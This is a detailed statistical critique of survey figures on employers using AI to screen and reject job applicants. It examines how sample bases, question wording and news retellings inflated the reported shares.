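HR Grapevine's *Employers increasingly turning to AI to handle recruitment process* made a larger error by merging two figures near 70%. These were the 68% of all companies that planned to use AI in hiring by the end of 2025 and the 71% of AI users that let it reject applicants. The article reported that almost 70% of employers intended to bring AI into recruitment "without human oversight". On the most likely base, the share planning to let AI reject people without review was 44%. HR Grapevine also said employers would rely more on AI for final hiring decisions, but Resume Builder published no figure for those. Its closest figure was the share letting AI reject applicants at all stages, which companies' plans would reduce from 21% to 16%.

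Other writers copied the numbers accurately but did not say which companies the percentages covered. *Majority of Firms to Adopt AI in Their Hiring Processes in 2025* (Sibayan, 2024), written for New York's society of accountants, reported that 51% of firms use AI and that 0.2% do not, without noting the contradiction. *How Many Companies Are Using AI to Review Resumes?*, a careers blog post by The Interview Guys, said that 83% of companies would screen résumés with AI by 2025. If that figure covered only the 68% of companies planning to use AI, the share of all companies was 56% (0.83 × 0.68).

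Egan's article for SHRM gave the 71% as a share of all business leaders surveyed. SHRM's own survey in February 2025 had found that only 43% of organizations used AI for any HR task. Taken at face value, the two figures would mean that more companies let AI reject candidates than used AI in HR at all.

The 2025 survey had a different problem, because two résumé sites each published it as their own. Resume.org's *1 in 3 Companies Anticipate AI Running Their Entire Hiring Process* (2025) is a press release about a Pollfish survey of 1,399 full-time US workers in August 2025. The sample size, month and results all match those of ResumeTemplates. The quotation from Dennison is also the same, except that Resume.org identifies Dennison as its head of career advising. Two separate surveys would not agree on dozens of percentages, so these are the same survey.

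The figures from Resume Builder (71%), ResumeTemplates (74%) and Resume.org (74%) come from two surveys with 2,347 respondents in total. Listed separately, they can easily be mistaken for three surveys of 3,746 people in close agreement, which counts one survey twice. The rejection figures are based only on the roughly 1,280 respondents whose companies used AI.

Most of the coverage used the Resume.org name, and the claim about rejection became stronger as it was repeated. Resume.org's release had already left out which respondents the percentage was based on and changed rejecting people "based on AI recommendations" to using AI to reject them. TechIntelPro's *AI in Hiring* (2025) gave the result as 74% of companies, and HRTech Edge's *AI Is Quietly Taking Over Hiring* rounded it up to 75%. Recruiting Headlines' *AI May Be the Future of Hiring, but Candidates Are Rejecting It* reported that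 three quarters of companies let AI reject candidates "without any human ever seeing their resume". The survey cannot support that claim, because the 35% who allowed rejection at any stage include companies that may do it after an interview, when people could well have read the résumé.

Human Resources Director's *AI could run hiring processes by end of 2026, poll suggests* also misreported the forecast. It attributed the 62% to all workers who knew about their company's hiring, when the share of all respondents was about 26% (0.57 × 0.74 × 0.62). The survey also found that 26% of AI users required human oversight of every rejection, but the article reported that 26% never used AI to reject candidates. A company where AI proposes rejections and a person checks each one requires that oversight but still uses AI to reject candidates.

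Academic papers have also relied on the 2024 survey. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, favour résumés they wrote. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. To show that employers screen with such models, the paper cited the New York accountants' article in one place and Resume Builder in another, as though they were independent sources. Resume Builder asked about "AI", which can mean much older software, and its report never mentions language models.

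*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cited the same survey, conducted two years earlier, to support its claim that employers increasingly screen applications with language models. In its experiment, nine models scored cover letters written by eleven. In the worst pairing, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones purely because of which model had written their letter. Neither experiment's results depend on the survey, but the number of real applicants affected depends on how many employers screen with language models, which Resume Builder did not ask.

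## The MyPerfectResume survey of 2026 and the share of applicants rejected

Resume Builder and ResumeTemplates asked managers whether AI rejects applicants, but neither published a figure for how many. MyPerfectResume, which sells a résumé builder, published one from its March 2026 survey. Of its 1,000 US respondents, 73% said their employer used AI in hiring decisions, and 65% said AI automatically rejected applicants before a person saw them. Based on respondents' answers about how many were rejected this way, the average employer's share was roughly 22% of applications. Even if every respondent answered correctly, the average could be anywhere from 15% to 30%.

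### The 89% check

If the 73% of employers that use AI in hiring decisions and the 65% that let it reject applicants are both shares of all respondents, then 89% of users (65/73) let it reject applicants. MyPerfectResume does not state whether they are, but its other figures suggest so. When asked how many applicants AI rejects, 65% chose one of four ranges and 5% said none, which leaves 30% unaccounted for. The answers about AI's mistakes leave 29%. Both remainders are close to the 27% of employers that do not use AI. It is possible but less likely that the percentages cover only users. In that case, about 30% of users would have no published answer for each question, and 47% of all employers would let AI reject applicants (0.65 × 0.73).

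The equivalent figures were 71% in Resume Builder's survey and 74% in ResumeTemplates'. The phrase "hiring decisions" may explain why the 89% is higher. A company that uses AI only to write job advertisements should answer no, and the remaining users would be more likely to let AI reject people. But this explanation makes the 73% harder to believe, because a narrower question should also produce fewer users, and 73% is almost three times the 27% that SHRM found using AI in any part of recruiting three months earlier.

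The company's respondents had reported unusually high AI use before. In MyPerfectResume's *Survey Finds 60% of HR Pros Say AI Improves Recruitment* (2024), 64% of 500 HR managers said they used AI in March 2024, compared with 26% of organizations in SHRM's survey two months earlier. The 2024 release was also careless about which respondents its percentages covered. It reported how often people who screen résumés with AI do so, but listed 18% of them as not using AI at all.

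The answer options probably raised the 2026 figure too. The four ranges add up to exactly 65%, so MyPerfectResume may have got its headline figure by adding them, without asking directly whether AI rejects anyone. It has not published the question. At most 3% of respondents could have answered "don't know", which is very few for a number that most companies would have to look up. A respondent who was unsure could have picked the lowest range as a safe guess, and would then have counted as working for an employer that lets AI reject applicants.

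The answers about layoffs also suggest that some respondents overstated their employer's use of AI. Only 26% said their employer did not use AI in layoff decisions, which implies that 74% did. But 52% said their employer used it for workforce planning, which included restructuring. At least 22% would then have used AI to decide on layoffs but not to plan a restructuring, which is unlikely. The 26% chose their answer in response to a question about fairness, so many respondents may simply have given their opinion of AI in layoffs. A year earlier, MyPerfectResume had surveyed 918 HR professionals through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and only 6% said that layoffs rested on human input alone. Employers are unlikely to have abandoned AI on that scale within a year, so the change of panel and wording probably explains most of the difference.

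The 89% is more plausible if respondents counted knockout questions as AI, since 84% of Enhancv's recruiters relied on them. There is also some evidence that software judges content, because 51% of MyPerfectResume's respondents, or 70% of those who used AI (51/73), said they used it to flag "risky" candidates, such as people with employment gaps or many short jobs. But a recruiter can respond to a flag by asking about the gap, and in MyPerfectResume's 2025 survey, 51% said the reason for a gap matters.

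Resume Genius, by contrast, concluded from its 2026 survey that hiring managers usually remain closely involved, with 49% still reviewing résumés personally. The two results are compatible if managers review only the résumés that the software lets through. Even so, 89% is probably far too high an estimate of automatic rejection based on content.

### From ranges to an average

The table gives three estimates of the average share of applications that AI rejects. Each is calculated by multiplying the share of employers in every range by the bottom, middle or top of that range and adding the results. The last three columns show how many percentage points each group contributes to the average.

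| Applicants rejected by AI | Share of employers | Bottom of range | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or employer does not use AI | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–25% | 26% | 0.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 26–50% | 25% | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 51–75% | 11% | 5.6 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Over 75% | 3% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Average employer | 97% | 14.7 | 22.4 | 30.3 |

The missing 3% of employers count as zero in these estimates. If they resembled the others, the middle estimate of 22.4% would rise by less than one point. Among employers where AI rejects anyone, the average share of applicants it rejects is about 35% (22.4/0.65). If the published percentages covered only employers that use AI, the average for all employers would fall to about 16%.

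Only 14% of employers fall in the top two ranges, which MyPerfectResume introduced with the words "High rejection rates are common". AI rejects a quarter of applicants or fewer at 58% of employers, counting those that don't use it.

### Why the average is not a share of applicants

MyPerfectResume also wrote that "for most job seekers today" the first decision-maker is an algorithm, but its survey counted employers, not job seekers. An average over employers gives a shop with 50 applicants the same weight as an airline with 50,000, and applications are spread very unevenly across employers. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reported an average of about 254 applicants per job on Greenhouse's platform. Greenhouse's chief executive, Daniel Chait, said that famous companies get tens of thousands of applicants for a single opening, while similar but lesser-known ones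 may get very few.

The estimate can change a lot depending on which employers receive the most applications. If the 14% of employers where AI rejects more than half of applicants each received ten times as many applications as any other employer, AI would reject about 48% of all applicants. If instead the 32% where AI rejects nobody each received ten times as many, AI would reject about 6%. The survey answers and the 22% average would be the same in both cases.

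The true share may well be above 22%, because SHRM found that large employers use AI more often, and they typically receive more applications in total. But Employ's *2026 Hiring Benchmarks*, which draws on 6,640 customers of its recruiting software, gives 312 applications per job at small businesses and 208 at large ones, so large employers receive more in total only if they advertise enough extra jobs. MyPerfectResume published no results by company size, so its figures cannot be reweighted to allow for these differences.

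Many of the ranges are also guesses. To answer accurately, a respondent needs to know how many applications the employer received across all its vacancies and how many the software rejected before anyone opened them. An ATS may hold both numbers, but few HR employees have much reason to add them up, and someone who handles only warehouse jobs may not know what happens to applications for office jobs.

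*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) drew on logs from the vendor pymetrics rather than on such guesses. It analysed 4.2 million applications submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5, which meant "do not recommend".

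This figure is fairly close to the 35% average among employers where AI rejects at least some applicants, but it only weakly supports that average. Most of the 156 employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion, positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, and the software assessed applicants through games instead of résumés. Some clients also saw the scores in three or five tiers. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how hiring managers used the recommendations, but they treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because people could not feasibly review so many applications by hand.

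### Mistakes that nobody saw

In the 2026 survey, 47% of respondents said AI "may have" filtered out candidates they would have advanced. Another 17% said this happens rarely, and 7% said it never happens. Among respondents who use AI, the shares are about 64%, 23% and 10%.

An employer normally cannot know how often its software rejects applicants by mistake. If the software rejects an application before anyone opens it, there is no human judgment to compare with its decision. Employers occasionally discover a mistake by accident, for instance when a manager asks what happened to a former colleague who applied. These cases do not show how often mistakes occur, because a mistake is much less likely to be noticed when nobody at the employer knows the applicant.

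To check systematically, an employer would have to review some of the rejected applications. Suppose software has rejected 1,000 people. A recruiter reads 100 of their applications, chosen at random and mixed with others so that the recruiter doesn't know which ones the software rejected. If the recruiter would have advanced four of the 100, the best estimate is that about 40 of the 1,000 rejections were mistakes by the recruiter's standards. MyPerfectResume does not report whether any respondent's employer had done this.

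Without such a check, the 47% mainly measures doubt. Almost any filter that handles hundreds of applications will reject somebody a recruiter would have kept, so "may have" is a safe answer for anyone whose software rejects people. The totals fit this explanation, since the 47% and the 17% add up to 64%, close to the 65% who said AI rejects applicants. Nearly everyone who reported automatic rejection may therefore also have conceded that it can go wrong. The 7% who said "never" may largely be the 5% whose AI rejects nobody. Any others who said "never" knew no more about the rejected applications than the people who answered "may have".

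When SHRM asked about mistakes that had actually happened, 9% of AI users in January 2024 reported any, compared with 64% here. SHRM's figure probably understates how many employers are affected, since it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The 64% includes mistakes that respondents only imagined. Neither figure measures how many applicants were wrongly rejected.

Even complete logs would not show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well. Bommasani and colleagues had the score for every application but no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell this even for the people who were rejected everywhere. An employer that reopens its rejected applications learns whom its recruiters would have advanced, which is what the survey asked about, but recruiters can also misjudge applicants.

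### Who the respondents were

MyPerfectResume's headline calls the 1,000 respondents employers, its introduction calls them hiring managers, and its methodology note calls them "human resources employees" involved in hiring and workforce decisions. If they did work in HR, they were more likely than other managers to know how the ATS was set up, which is a strength of the survey. But the "65% of employers" figure is a share of respondents, not of companies.

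The note also calls the survey "nationally representative" without specifying what population it represents. It gives figures for only one characteristic of the respondents, age, with 44% aged 44 to 60, 36% aged 28 to 43, and the rest younger or older. A sample could match the ages of American HR staff and still draw far too many people from large technology companies. To represent employers, it would need to match them in size and industry, but MyPerfectResume published neither breakdown. It also did not mention weighting the answers, which came from Pollfish.

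### How news reports retold the result

*73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* (O'Bannon, 2026) gave the fullest account, including the 27% who did not use AI and the 5% whose AI rejected nobody. But the article reported the 47% inconsistently. It said near the top that AI "may have" filtered out good candidates and further down that it "has" done so, which presents a suspicion as an observed fact.

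O'Connor (2026), in *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds*, kept the words "may have" but did not tell readers of the British *Workplace Journal* that the respondents were American. Both articles also said AI influences promotions, but MyPerfectResume's report gives no figure for this.

*Hiring managers deploy AI to filter surging applications*, an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director (HRD), reports that half of employers using AI said it automatically rejects up to 50% of applications. This probably understates the share. The two lower ranges add up to 51%, but most likely as a share of all respondents. Among AI users, the figure would be about 70% (51/73).

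Shorter accounts left out details needed to judge the numbers. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a news item from Wisconsin's institute of accountants, called it a "national survey of hiring managers" and named neither the company behind it nor the polling platform. Apeejay News' *AI is becoming a key decision-maker in US hiring practices* omitted the sample size as well. It reported that AI rejects more than 75% of applicants in some cases, but not that only 3% of respondents, or about 30 people, chose that answer.

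## The Resume Genius surveys and the effect of question wording

MyPerfectResume found that AI rejects applicants before anyone sees them at 65% of employers. Resume Genius surveyed 1,000 hiring managers on the same polling platform, Pollfish, but gave them a wider range of answers. Of these managers, 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19% said that it screens some out by rules that people set. The different answer choices probably explain much of the gap between 65% and the combined 25%, although nobody has asked the same respondents both questions.

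### Four answers about what AI may do

For its *2026 Hiring Insights Report*, Resume Genius asked how much authority AI has in hiring at the respondent's company.

| Answer | Share of all respondents | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends or ranks candidates, but people make all final hiring decisions | 32% | 41% |
| AI gives administrative support only | 22% | 28% |
| AI screens out some candidates by rules that people set | 19% | 24% |
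| AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review | 6% | 8% |

The four answers add up to 79%, which is also the share of respondents whose companies use AI in hiring. So each of these respondents apparently picked one answer, and the published percentages are shares of all respondents. Dividing them by 0.79 gives the right-hand column. In total, 25% of all respondents, or about 32% of those whose companies use AI in hiring, chose one of the last two answers.

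The 19% answer covers both knockout questions and minimum match scores, so it doesn't separate content-based automatic rejection from simple eligibility checks. It also doesn't specify when the screening happens, but Resume Genius announced that 19% of hiring managers use AI to "purposefully screen out" applications before a human review. The 19% could include companies whose software rejects people after a recruiter has phoned them, which doesn't match the announcement's description.

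The 6% also doesn't exactly measure rejection without human review. The answer covers companies with "limited" review, and a company that lets AI invite the best-scoring applicants to interview but leaves every rejection to a recruiter could also choose it. Some companies that reject applicants automatically may be among the 32%. If software turns away 900 of 1,000 applicants and a manager chooses among the other 100, people still make all the final hiring decisions. The 25% could therefore be too high or too low.

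When another question in the survey listed uses of AI, 35% of respondents said their company screens or ranks applications with it, yet 57% had chosen an answer in which AI ranks candidates, screens them out or moves them along. At least 22% of respondents therefore chose one of those answers without selecting screening or ranking from the list. Some may have been thinking of AI that suggests people to contact, since 32% reported using AI to find candidates.

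The list format may also have lowered the 35% figure, if respondents had to tick every use that applied. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, randomly assigned people either to tick items in a list or to answer yes or no to each item. The yes-or-no format consistently produced higher figures, which Pew judged more accurate. People can easily skip a box that applies to them, so a higher figure from a yes-or-no question is not necessarily exaggerated.

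### The question about applicant tracking systems

Resume Genius also asked managers how they use their ATS. It reported that 49% still review résumés personally and use the ATS to flag, rank or organize them, while 37% let it screen out applications using criteria they set. It did not give the base for either figure.

The two figures add up to 86%, but only 71% of respondents said their company has an ATS. If both are shares of all respondents, at least 15% (49 + 37 − 71) must have chosen both answers. That is possible if the question allowed several answers, but the two descriptions look like alternatives. The percentages more likely cover only respondents whose companies have an ATS. In that case, about 26% of all companies (0.37 × 0.71) let the ATS screen out applications.

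This is almost the same as the 25% from the question about AI. The two figures probably describe many of the same companies. An ATS can apply such criteria without any AI, so a good part of the 25% is likely ordinary rule-based filtering.

Later accounts made the ATS result sound more definite. Resume Genius's *Resume Statistics* (2026) reported that 71% of companies use an ATS and that 37% say candidates are "screened out before being seen by an employer". This wording omits the criteria that managers set and makes the 37% look like a share of all companies. Workplace Journal's *A third of managers rely on applicant tracking systems* kept the criteria but reported that 49% of managers personally review "most" résumés. In the same article, Nathan Soto, a career expert at Resume Genius, said that only half review "each resume they receive". The original report did not specify "most" or "each".

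*8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports all four answers about AI accurately. It also quotes Eva Chan of Resume Genius, who said job seekers' biggest mistake is "assuming a human reads their resume first". Her warning is reasonable if it also refers to software that ranks résumés for a person to read later, but the survey does not show that most companies let AI reject applicants.

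### How much the wording can explain

The table compares the four Pollfish surveys. Resume Genius did not give the survey dates for its Hiring Insights report, but a later report attributes matching results to a 2025 survey of 1,000 managers.

| Survey | Answers counted | Share of AI users | Share of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder, October 2024 | AI rejects at all stages, or only at résumé screening | 71% | 36% |
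| ResumeTemplates, August 2025 | Company rejects on AI recommendations at any stage, or only at the start | 74% | 42% |
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | AI rejects some applicants before a person sees them | 89% | 65% |
| Resume Genius, 2025 | AI screens out by human rules, or advances or rejects with limited review | 32% | 25% |
| Resume Genius, 2025 | AI advances or rejects with limited review | 8% | 6% |

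The Resume Genius respondents reported the highest use of AI of the four groups, at 79%, so lower use cannot explain the low Resume Genius figures. Some of the companies that use AI do so only for administration, which lowers the share of users that let it reject anyone. But excluding them raises that share only to 44% (25/57), still far below 71%.

The answer options are a better explanation. In Resume Builder's published results, two of the three answers had AI rejecting people without oversight. The third, human oversight of every rejection, had to cover both companies whose recruiters check each AI decision and companies that only use AI to write job advertisements. Resume Genius had a separate answer for each. Its most popular answer, that AI ranks applicants while people decide, would also have suited many companies that reject people "based on AI recommendations", in ResumeTemplates'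 words.

Adding that 32% to the 25% gives 57% of all companies, or 72% of those using AI, which is between Resume Builder's 71% and ResumeTemplates' 74%. The close match is partly luck, and there is no proof that managers would have switched answers in this way. Still, all three surveys could be describing much the same practices, with two counting the companies in the middle as rejecting by AI and the third counting them as leaving decisions to people.

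The number of answers also matters if some respondents click without reading. Two of Resume Builder's three answers let AI reject people, so random clicking pulls that survey's result towards 67%. Resume Genius offered four answers, so random clicking pulls its result towards 50% of AI users if the last two answers are combined, or 25% if only the last is counted.

The order of the answers can also affect results. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analysed a Pew opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults. Across 13 questions with randomized answer order, an answer gained an average of seven percentage points when it was listed first. The résumé companies have not published the order of their answers or said whether they varied it.

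Yes-or-no questions are also open to agreement bias, the tendency to answer "yes" or "true" whatever the question. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by randomly giving people either a political claim or its negation. If nobody had this tendency, the share accepting a claim would equal the share rejecting its negation. On the Lucid platform, measured belief in the claim was higher when people saw the claim than when they saw its negation, by about 15 points in the original 2020 experiment and 12 points in a 2025 repeat. On a better panel, the difference was about five points. Cruz and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between the competing statements, which is closer to what Resume Genius did.

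Even a 15-point effect from agreement bias would explain less than half of the 40-point gap between MyPerfectResume's 65% and Resume Genius's 25%. MyPerfectResume used a mix of yes-or-no and other questions. If its 65% came from adding up ranges, agreement bias in the strict sense may not have affected it.

The share of employers reported to use AI for a hiring task depends on how often they must use it to be counted. Liu, Eaton and colleagues surveyed 233 organizations in 2023 for *Shaping the Future of Recruitment* and asked those with AI hiring tools how often they used them for each task. For scoring and ranking candidates, 7% answered always, 11% often, 20% sometimes, 16% rarely and 46% never. The share using AI for this task is therefore 54% if any use counts, but 18% if only "often" and "always" count. For carrying out decisions, which includes recommending rejections and notifying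 applicants, 68% used AI at least rarely but only 19% always did. A yes-or-no question would have grouped companies that did this once with those that did it for every vacancy.

*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026), a later paper based on New Jersey employers, again used a finer measure than the usual yes-or-no one and found modest use of AI at every stage of hiring.

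The best evidence that wording alone can produce large differences comes from a survey outside hiring. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses about AI, and in November 2025 it replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" in its question. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a blog post from the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, reports that measured use then jumped from about 10% to 17%. The jump came from the new wording, which let businesses count marketing, administration and other uses that the old question left out. The same proportional increase would raise Resume Genius's 25% to about 42%, which matches ResumeTemplates' figure but is still below MyPerfectResume's 65%.

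The four hiring surveys cannot isolate the effect of wording in this way, because they also had different kinds of respondents and spanned about a year and a half in which AI use was growing. The San Francisco Fed's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* compared general surveys of AI use and concluded that they probably disagreed more because of differences in their samples and in what they counted, such as firms or workers, than because of question framing. To measure the effect of wording on the rejection figures, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different question.

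A lower figure from a more detailed question isn't necessarily more accurate. Managers who worry about discrimination lawsuits or want to look responsible may choose "Humans make all final hiring decisions" even if it isn't true. Resume Genius offered that answer and MyPerfectResume, as far as its published results show, did not. The Resume Genius survey may therefore have undercounted automatic rejection, and the MyPerfectResume survey may have overcounted it.

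### The CandE benchmark

More detailed questions can also raise a figure, as happened in the Candidate Experience (CandE) benchmark. This annual study is run by Survale, which sells software for collecting feedback from job applicants. Employers volunteer to be rated by applicants and compete for awards. Survale's *AI Misconceptions and Recruiting Reality Checks* (2025) reported that about 20% of participating employers used AI recruiting technology in 2024, and that "very few" used it to select candidates when they applied.

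In 2025 Survale asked more specifically which kinds of AI employers used, and 39% of those in North America said they used it to screen, match or rank applications. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* defines this use as screening, matching or ranking "for further screening or disposition". Disposition is a recruiting term for deciding what happens to an application, including rejecting it. The 39% therefore includes employers that only sort applications for a recruiter as well as any that automatically reject the lowest scorers. Survale wrote that applicants who believe AI is screening them out are still wrong, despite the increased use of these tools.

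Survale's *2025 Candidate Experience (CandE) Benchmark Research* describes the 39% as a rise from "near-zero reported usage in 2024", but most of that rise probably came from a change in the survey's questions. In *Communication and Feedback Loops Will Always Be the Greatest Recruiting Investments* (2025), Survale acknowledged that it had not specifically asked about application screening before, and the table there has no 2024 figure for it. The same table gives both years for seven other kinds of AI. Three of them fell, and the largest rise was 14 points, for finding outside candidates with a virtual assistant. A rise from almost nothing to 39% would be nearly three times as large.

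The 39% is close to the 35% of hiring managers who told Resume Genius that their companies screen or rank applications with AI. Similar wording gave similar results in two very different samples, but this is limited evidence. SHRM's two 2025 surveys produced much lower figures, 10% and 16%, so the results clearly depend on who answers as well as what they are asked.

Employer size accounts for some of that difference. In the CandE study, 46% of North American employers with at least 2,500 workers used AI to screen, compared with 20% of smaller ones. The sample is also small. Only 110 organizations registered worldwide, so the 39% represents at most about 43 employers. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points. The study does improve on the Pollfish surveys by counting organizations instead of individual respondents.

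### The June 2026 survey

Resume Genius used Pollfish again to survey 1,500 hiring managers between 4 and 6 June 2026. The *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) found that 58% used AI to screen résumés and applications, compared with 35% in 2025. The share using AI anywhere in recruitment rose much less, from 82% to 87%.

A 23-point rise is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the difference would be about four points for random samples. But Resume Genius warned that some wording and answer choices had changed and that readers should treat the comparisons as "directional", meaning that they indicate whether something rose or fell but not by how much. The 2025 item covered screening or ranking. The 2026 item covered only screening, and a separate item covered matching candidates to jobs by skills (44%). Removing ranking should have lowered the figure if it had any effect,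 so this change does not explain the rise.

Other changes between the surveys might have affected the results. The 2025 survey admitted only people directly responsible for hiring, while the 2026 survey accepted people who were "part of the hiring team", according to the methodology note in Resume Genius's separate report on AI. That would bring in more recruiters, who are more likely to know what the software does. Respondents also reported more uses of AI, averaging just over three from the 2026 list compared with just over two in 2025. Companies may have been extending AI to more tasks, but a longer or differently presented list could also have raised the average.

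The June report puts AI use in 2025 at 82%, but the Hiring Insights report puts it at 79%. Resume Genius does not explain the difference, which could come from respondents who ticked a use of AI but chose none of the four answers about its authority. The methodology note in the AI report also gives a target of 1,000 participants, not 1,500. The correct number is almost certainly 1,500, because the four age groups in the main report add up to exactly that.

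Résumé screening with AI probably became more common between the two surveys, but by an unknown amount. The 58% should not replace the earlier 25%, because neither report on the June survey gives a figure for automatic rejection. *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire* (O'Bannon, 2026) correctly described screening as the most common use, but the 87% in its headline is a share of hiring managers, not employers.

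### Answers by age

Resume Genius broke down some results by age, which allows a rough test of accuracy. In the Hiring Insights survey, 85% of Gen Z managers (those under about 30) said their company uses an ATS, compared with 75% of Millennials, 67% of Gen X and 35% of Baby Boomers. Whether a company has an ATS does not depend on the age of the person answering, so if the answers are accurate, managers of different ages must work at very different companies.

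They probably do to some extent. *The State of Applicant Tracking Systems 2018* (2018) found that 87% of organizations with at least 1,000 employees had an ATS, compared with 49% of smaller ones. *Tech savvy HR*, from the CIPD, the British professional body for HR, similarly found that respondents at very large organizations were twice as likely to report recruitment software as those at medium-sized ones. An older manager may own a small firm that hires twice a year, while a 25-year-old manager may run shifts for a restaurant chain that handles every application through an ATS.

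However, for size to explain the gap, the generations would have to work for organizations of very different sizes. At the 2018 rates, about 95% of the Gen Z managers would have to work for organizations with at least 1,000 employees to produce 85%. Baby Boomers' 35% is below the 49% for smaller organizations, so they would have to be concentrated in the smallest firms, where ATSs are presumably rarer still. Both are possible, but size alone probably doesn't explain the whole 50-point gap, especially as more companies have probably bought an ATS since 2018.

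Some managers may not know the answer, and even daily users of the software may know it only by its brand name. Mistaken answers are common in research on employers. In three studies, Wright, Gardner and colleagues found large measurement error when a single respondent described an organization's HR practices.

Some answers may also be false, particularly in the youngest group. Mercer found that careless or dishonest respondents in opt-in polls often claim to be under 30, perhaps because pollsters are short of young people and giving a young age makes it easier to qualify. Among respondents who gave an age of 18 to 29, 10% said yes to at least ten of 15 questions, many about uncommon things, compared with 7% of all adults. In an earlier Pew Research Center experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

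False answers at that rate would not fully explain the 85% figure for Gen Z. If one in ten Gen Z respondents said yes to everything and the rest said yes at the overall rate of 71%, the result would be 74%. The rate of false answers could be higher in a survey that pays only hiring managers, because more people have to lie to get in. But nearly half of the Gen Z respondents would have to say yes to everything for false answers alone to produce the 85% figure.

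Answers to a question about skills also hint that some young managers responded carelessly. Respondents chose an average of about three priorities from a list of nine, so random clicking would give each skill about 32%. Gen Z managers came fairly close to this, with 37% choosing AI skills, 35% communication and 25% critical thinking. Baby Boomers had clear preferences, at 13%, 70% and 63% for the same skills. However, young managers may really have more varied priorities, and Resume Genius published results by age for only these three skills.

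The June survey had a similar age gap for AI. Résumé screening with AI ranged from 68% among Gen Z managers to 45% among Baby Boomers, and AI-assisted video interviews from 40% to 10%. Only 75 of the 1,500 respondents were Gen Z, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points even before allowing for false answers. False answers from such a small group would have little effect on the total, since leaving the group out would lower the overall figure for AI screening only from 58% to about 57%.

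The gap between Millennials and Baby Boomers therefore matters more for the headline figures. Real differences between workplaces and gaps in managers' knowledge are more likely to explain it than fraud. Resume Genius did not publish a breakdown by age of the answers about AI's authority, but managers who are unsure whether their company has an ATS are unlikely to know whether it rejects people automatically. A pollster could measure this error by asking two or three people at each company the same questions and counting how often they disagree.

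## Enhancv's interviews with 25 recruiters

Enhancv interviewed 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025, which allowed for follow-up questions that the multiple-choice Pollfish surveys did not. Two of the recruiters (8%) had an applicant tracking system that automatically rejected applicants because of what their résumés contained or lacked. Enhancv, which sells a résumé builder, concluded that automatic rejection is largely a myth. The interviews suggest that rejection based on résumé content is uncommon, but the sample is small, and the 8% excludes knockout questions and applications that recruiters never open.

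### What the 8% counts

Enhancv defined its terms more clearly than most of the larger surveys. Automatic rejection means the ATS moves a candidate to "rejected" without human review. Content-based rejection is automatic rejection triggered by a rule about the résumé, such as a match score below 75% or fewer than seven of ten required skills. Enhancv counted knockout questions separately, even where the employer let the software reject applicants who failed them.

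By these definitions, a knockout question that rejects people directly is automatic rejection. Enhancv still summed up the interviews as "ATS systems don't reject resumes. People do." Kristin Palumbo, a senior recruiter in educational publishing, told Enhancv that applicants without a required bachelor's degree are "automatically knocked out of the process". An employer that automatically rejects applicants only in this way counts towards the 92% whose systems supposedly reject nobody.

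Knockout questions can arguably be treated separately because the software has nothing to interpret, but the same requirement can be applied through a knockout question or through content-based rejection. Jobs & Hire's *Your Résumé vs. Oblivion* (2012), a copy of a Wall Street Journal article, described how the bank PNC filtered out applicants for teller jobs whose résumés did not show two to three years of cash handling. This is content-based rejection, but Enhancv would have called it a knockout question if PNC had asked about cash handling on the application form, even though the bank would have turned away much the same people.

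Enhancv does not report how many of the 25 recruiters let knockout questions reject applicants without human review. The share with any kind of automatic rejection could therefore be as low as 8%, if all the others send applicants who fail these questions to a recruiter, or above 84%, if none do.

Knockout questions may also reject many more applicants than content-based rules do. Vickie Marandina, a vice president of human resources, estimated that a single question about residence and visa sponsorship knocks out about 30% of applicants for the company's technical jobs. If that rate were typical and every employer received the same number of applications, knockout questions at 84% of employers would remove about 25% of applications (0.84 × 0.30). Content-based rules at 8% of employers would remove only 6%, even if they rejected three quarters of applicants (0.08 × 0.75). Marandina's figure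 is one person's guess about technical jobs and is probably too high for most others, but knockout questions, which Enhancv left out, could easily remove more applicants than content-based rules.

### How much two recruiters out of 25 can show

Enhancv gives the result as "8% ± 6 at 90% confidence", but the usual approximation gives a margin of about 9 points. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. Here that is √(0.08 × 0.92/25), or 5.4 percentage points, which is multiplied by 1.645 for 90% confidence. A margin of 6 points would correspond to only about 73% confidence.

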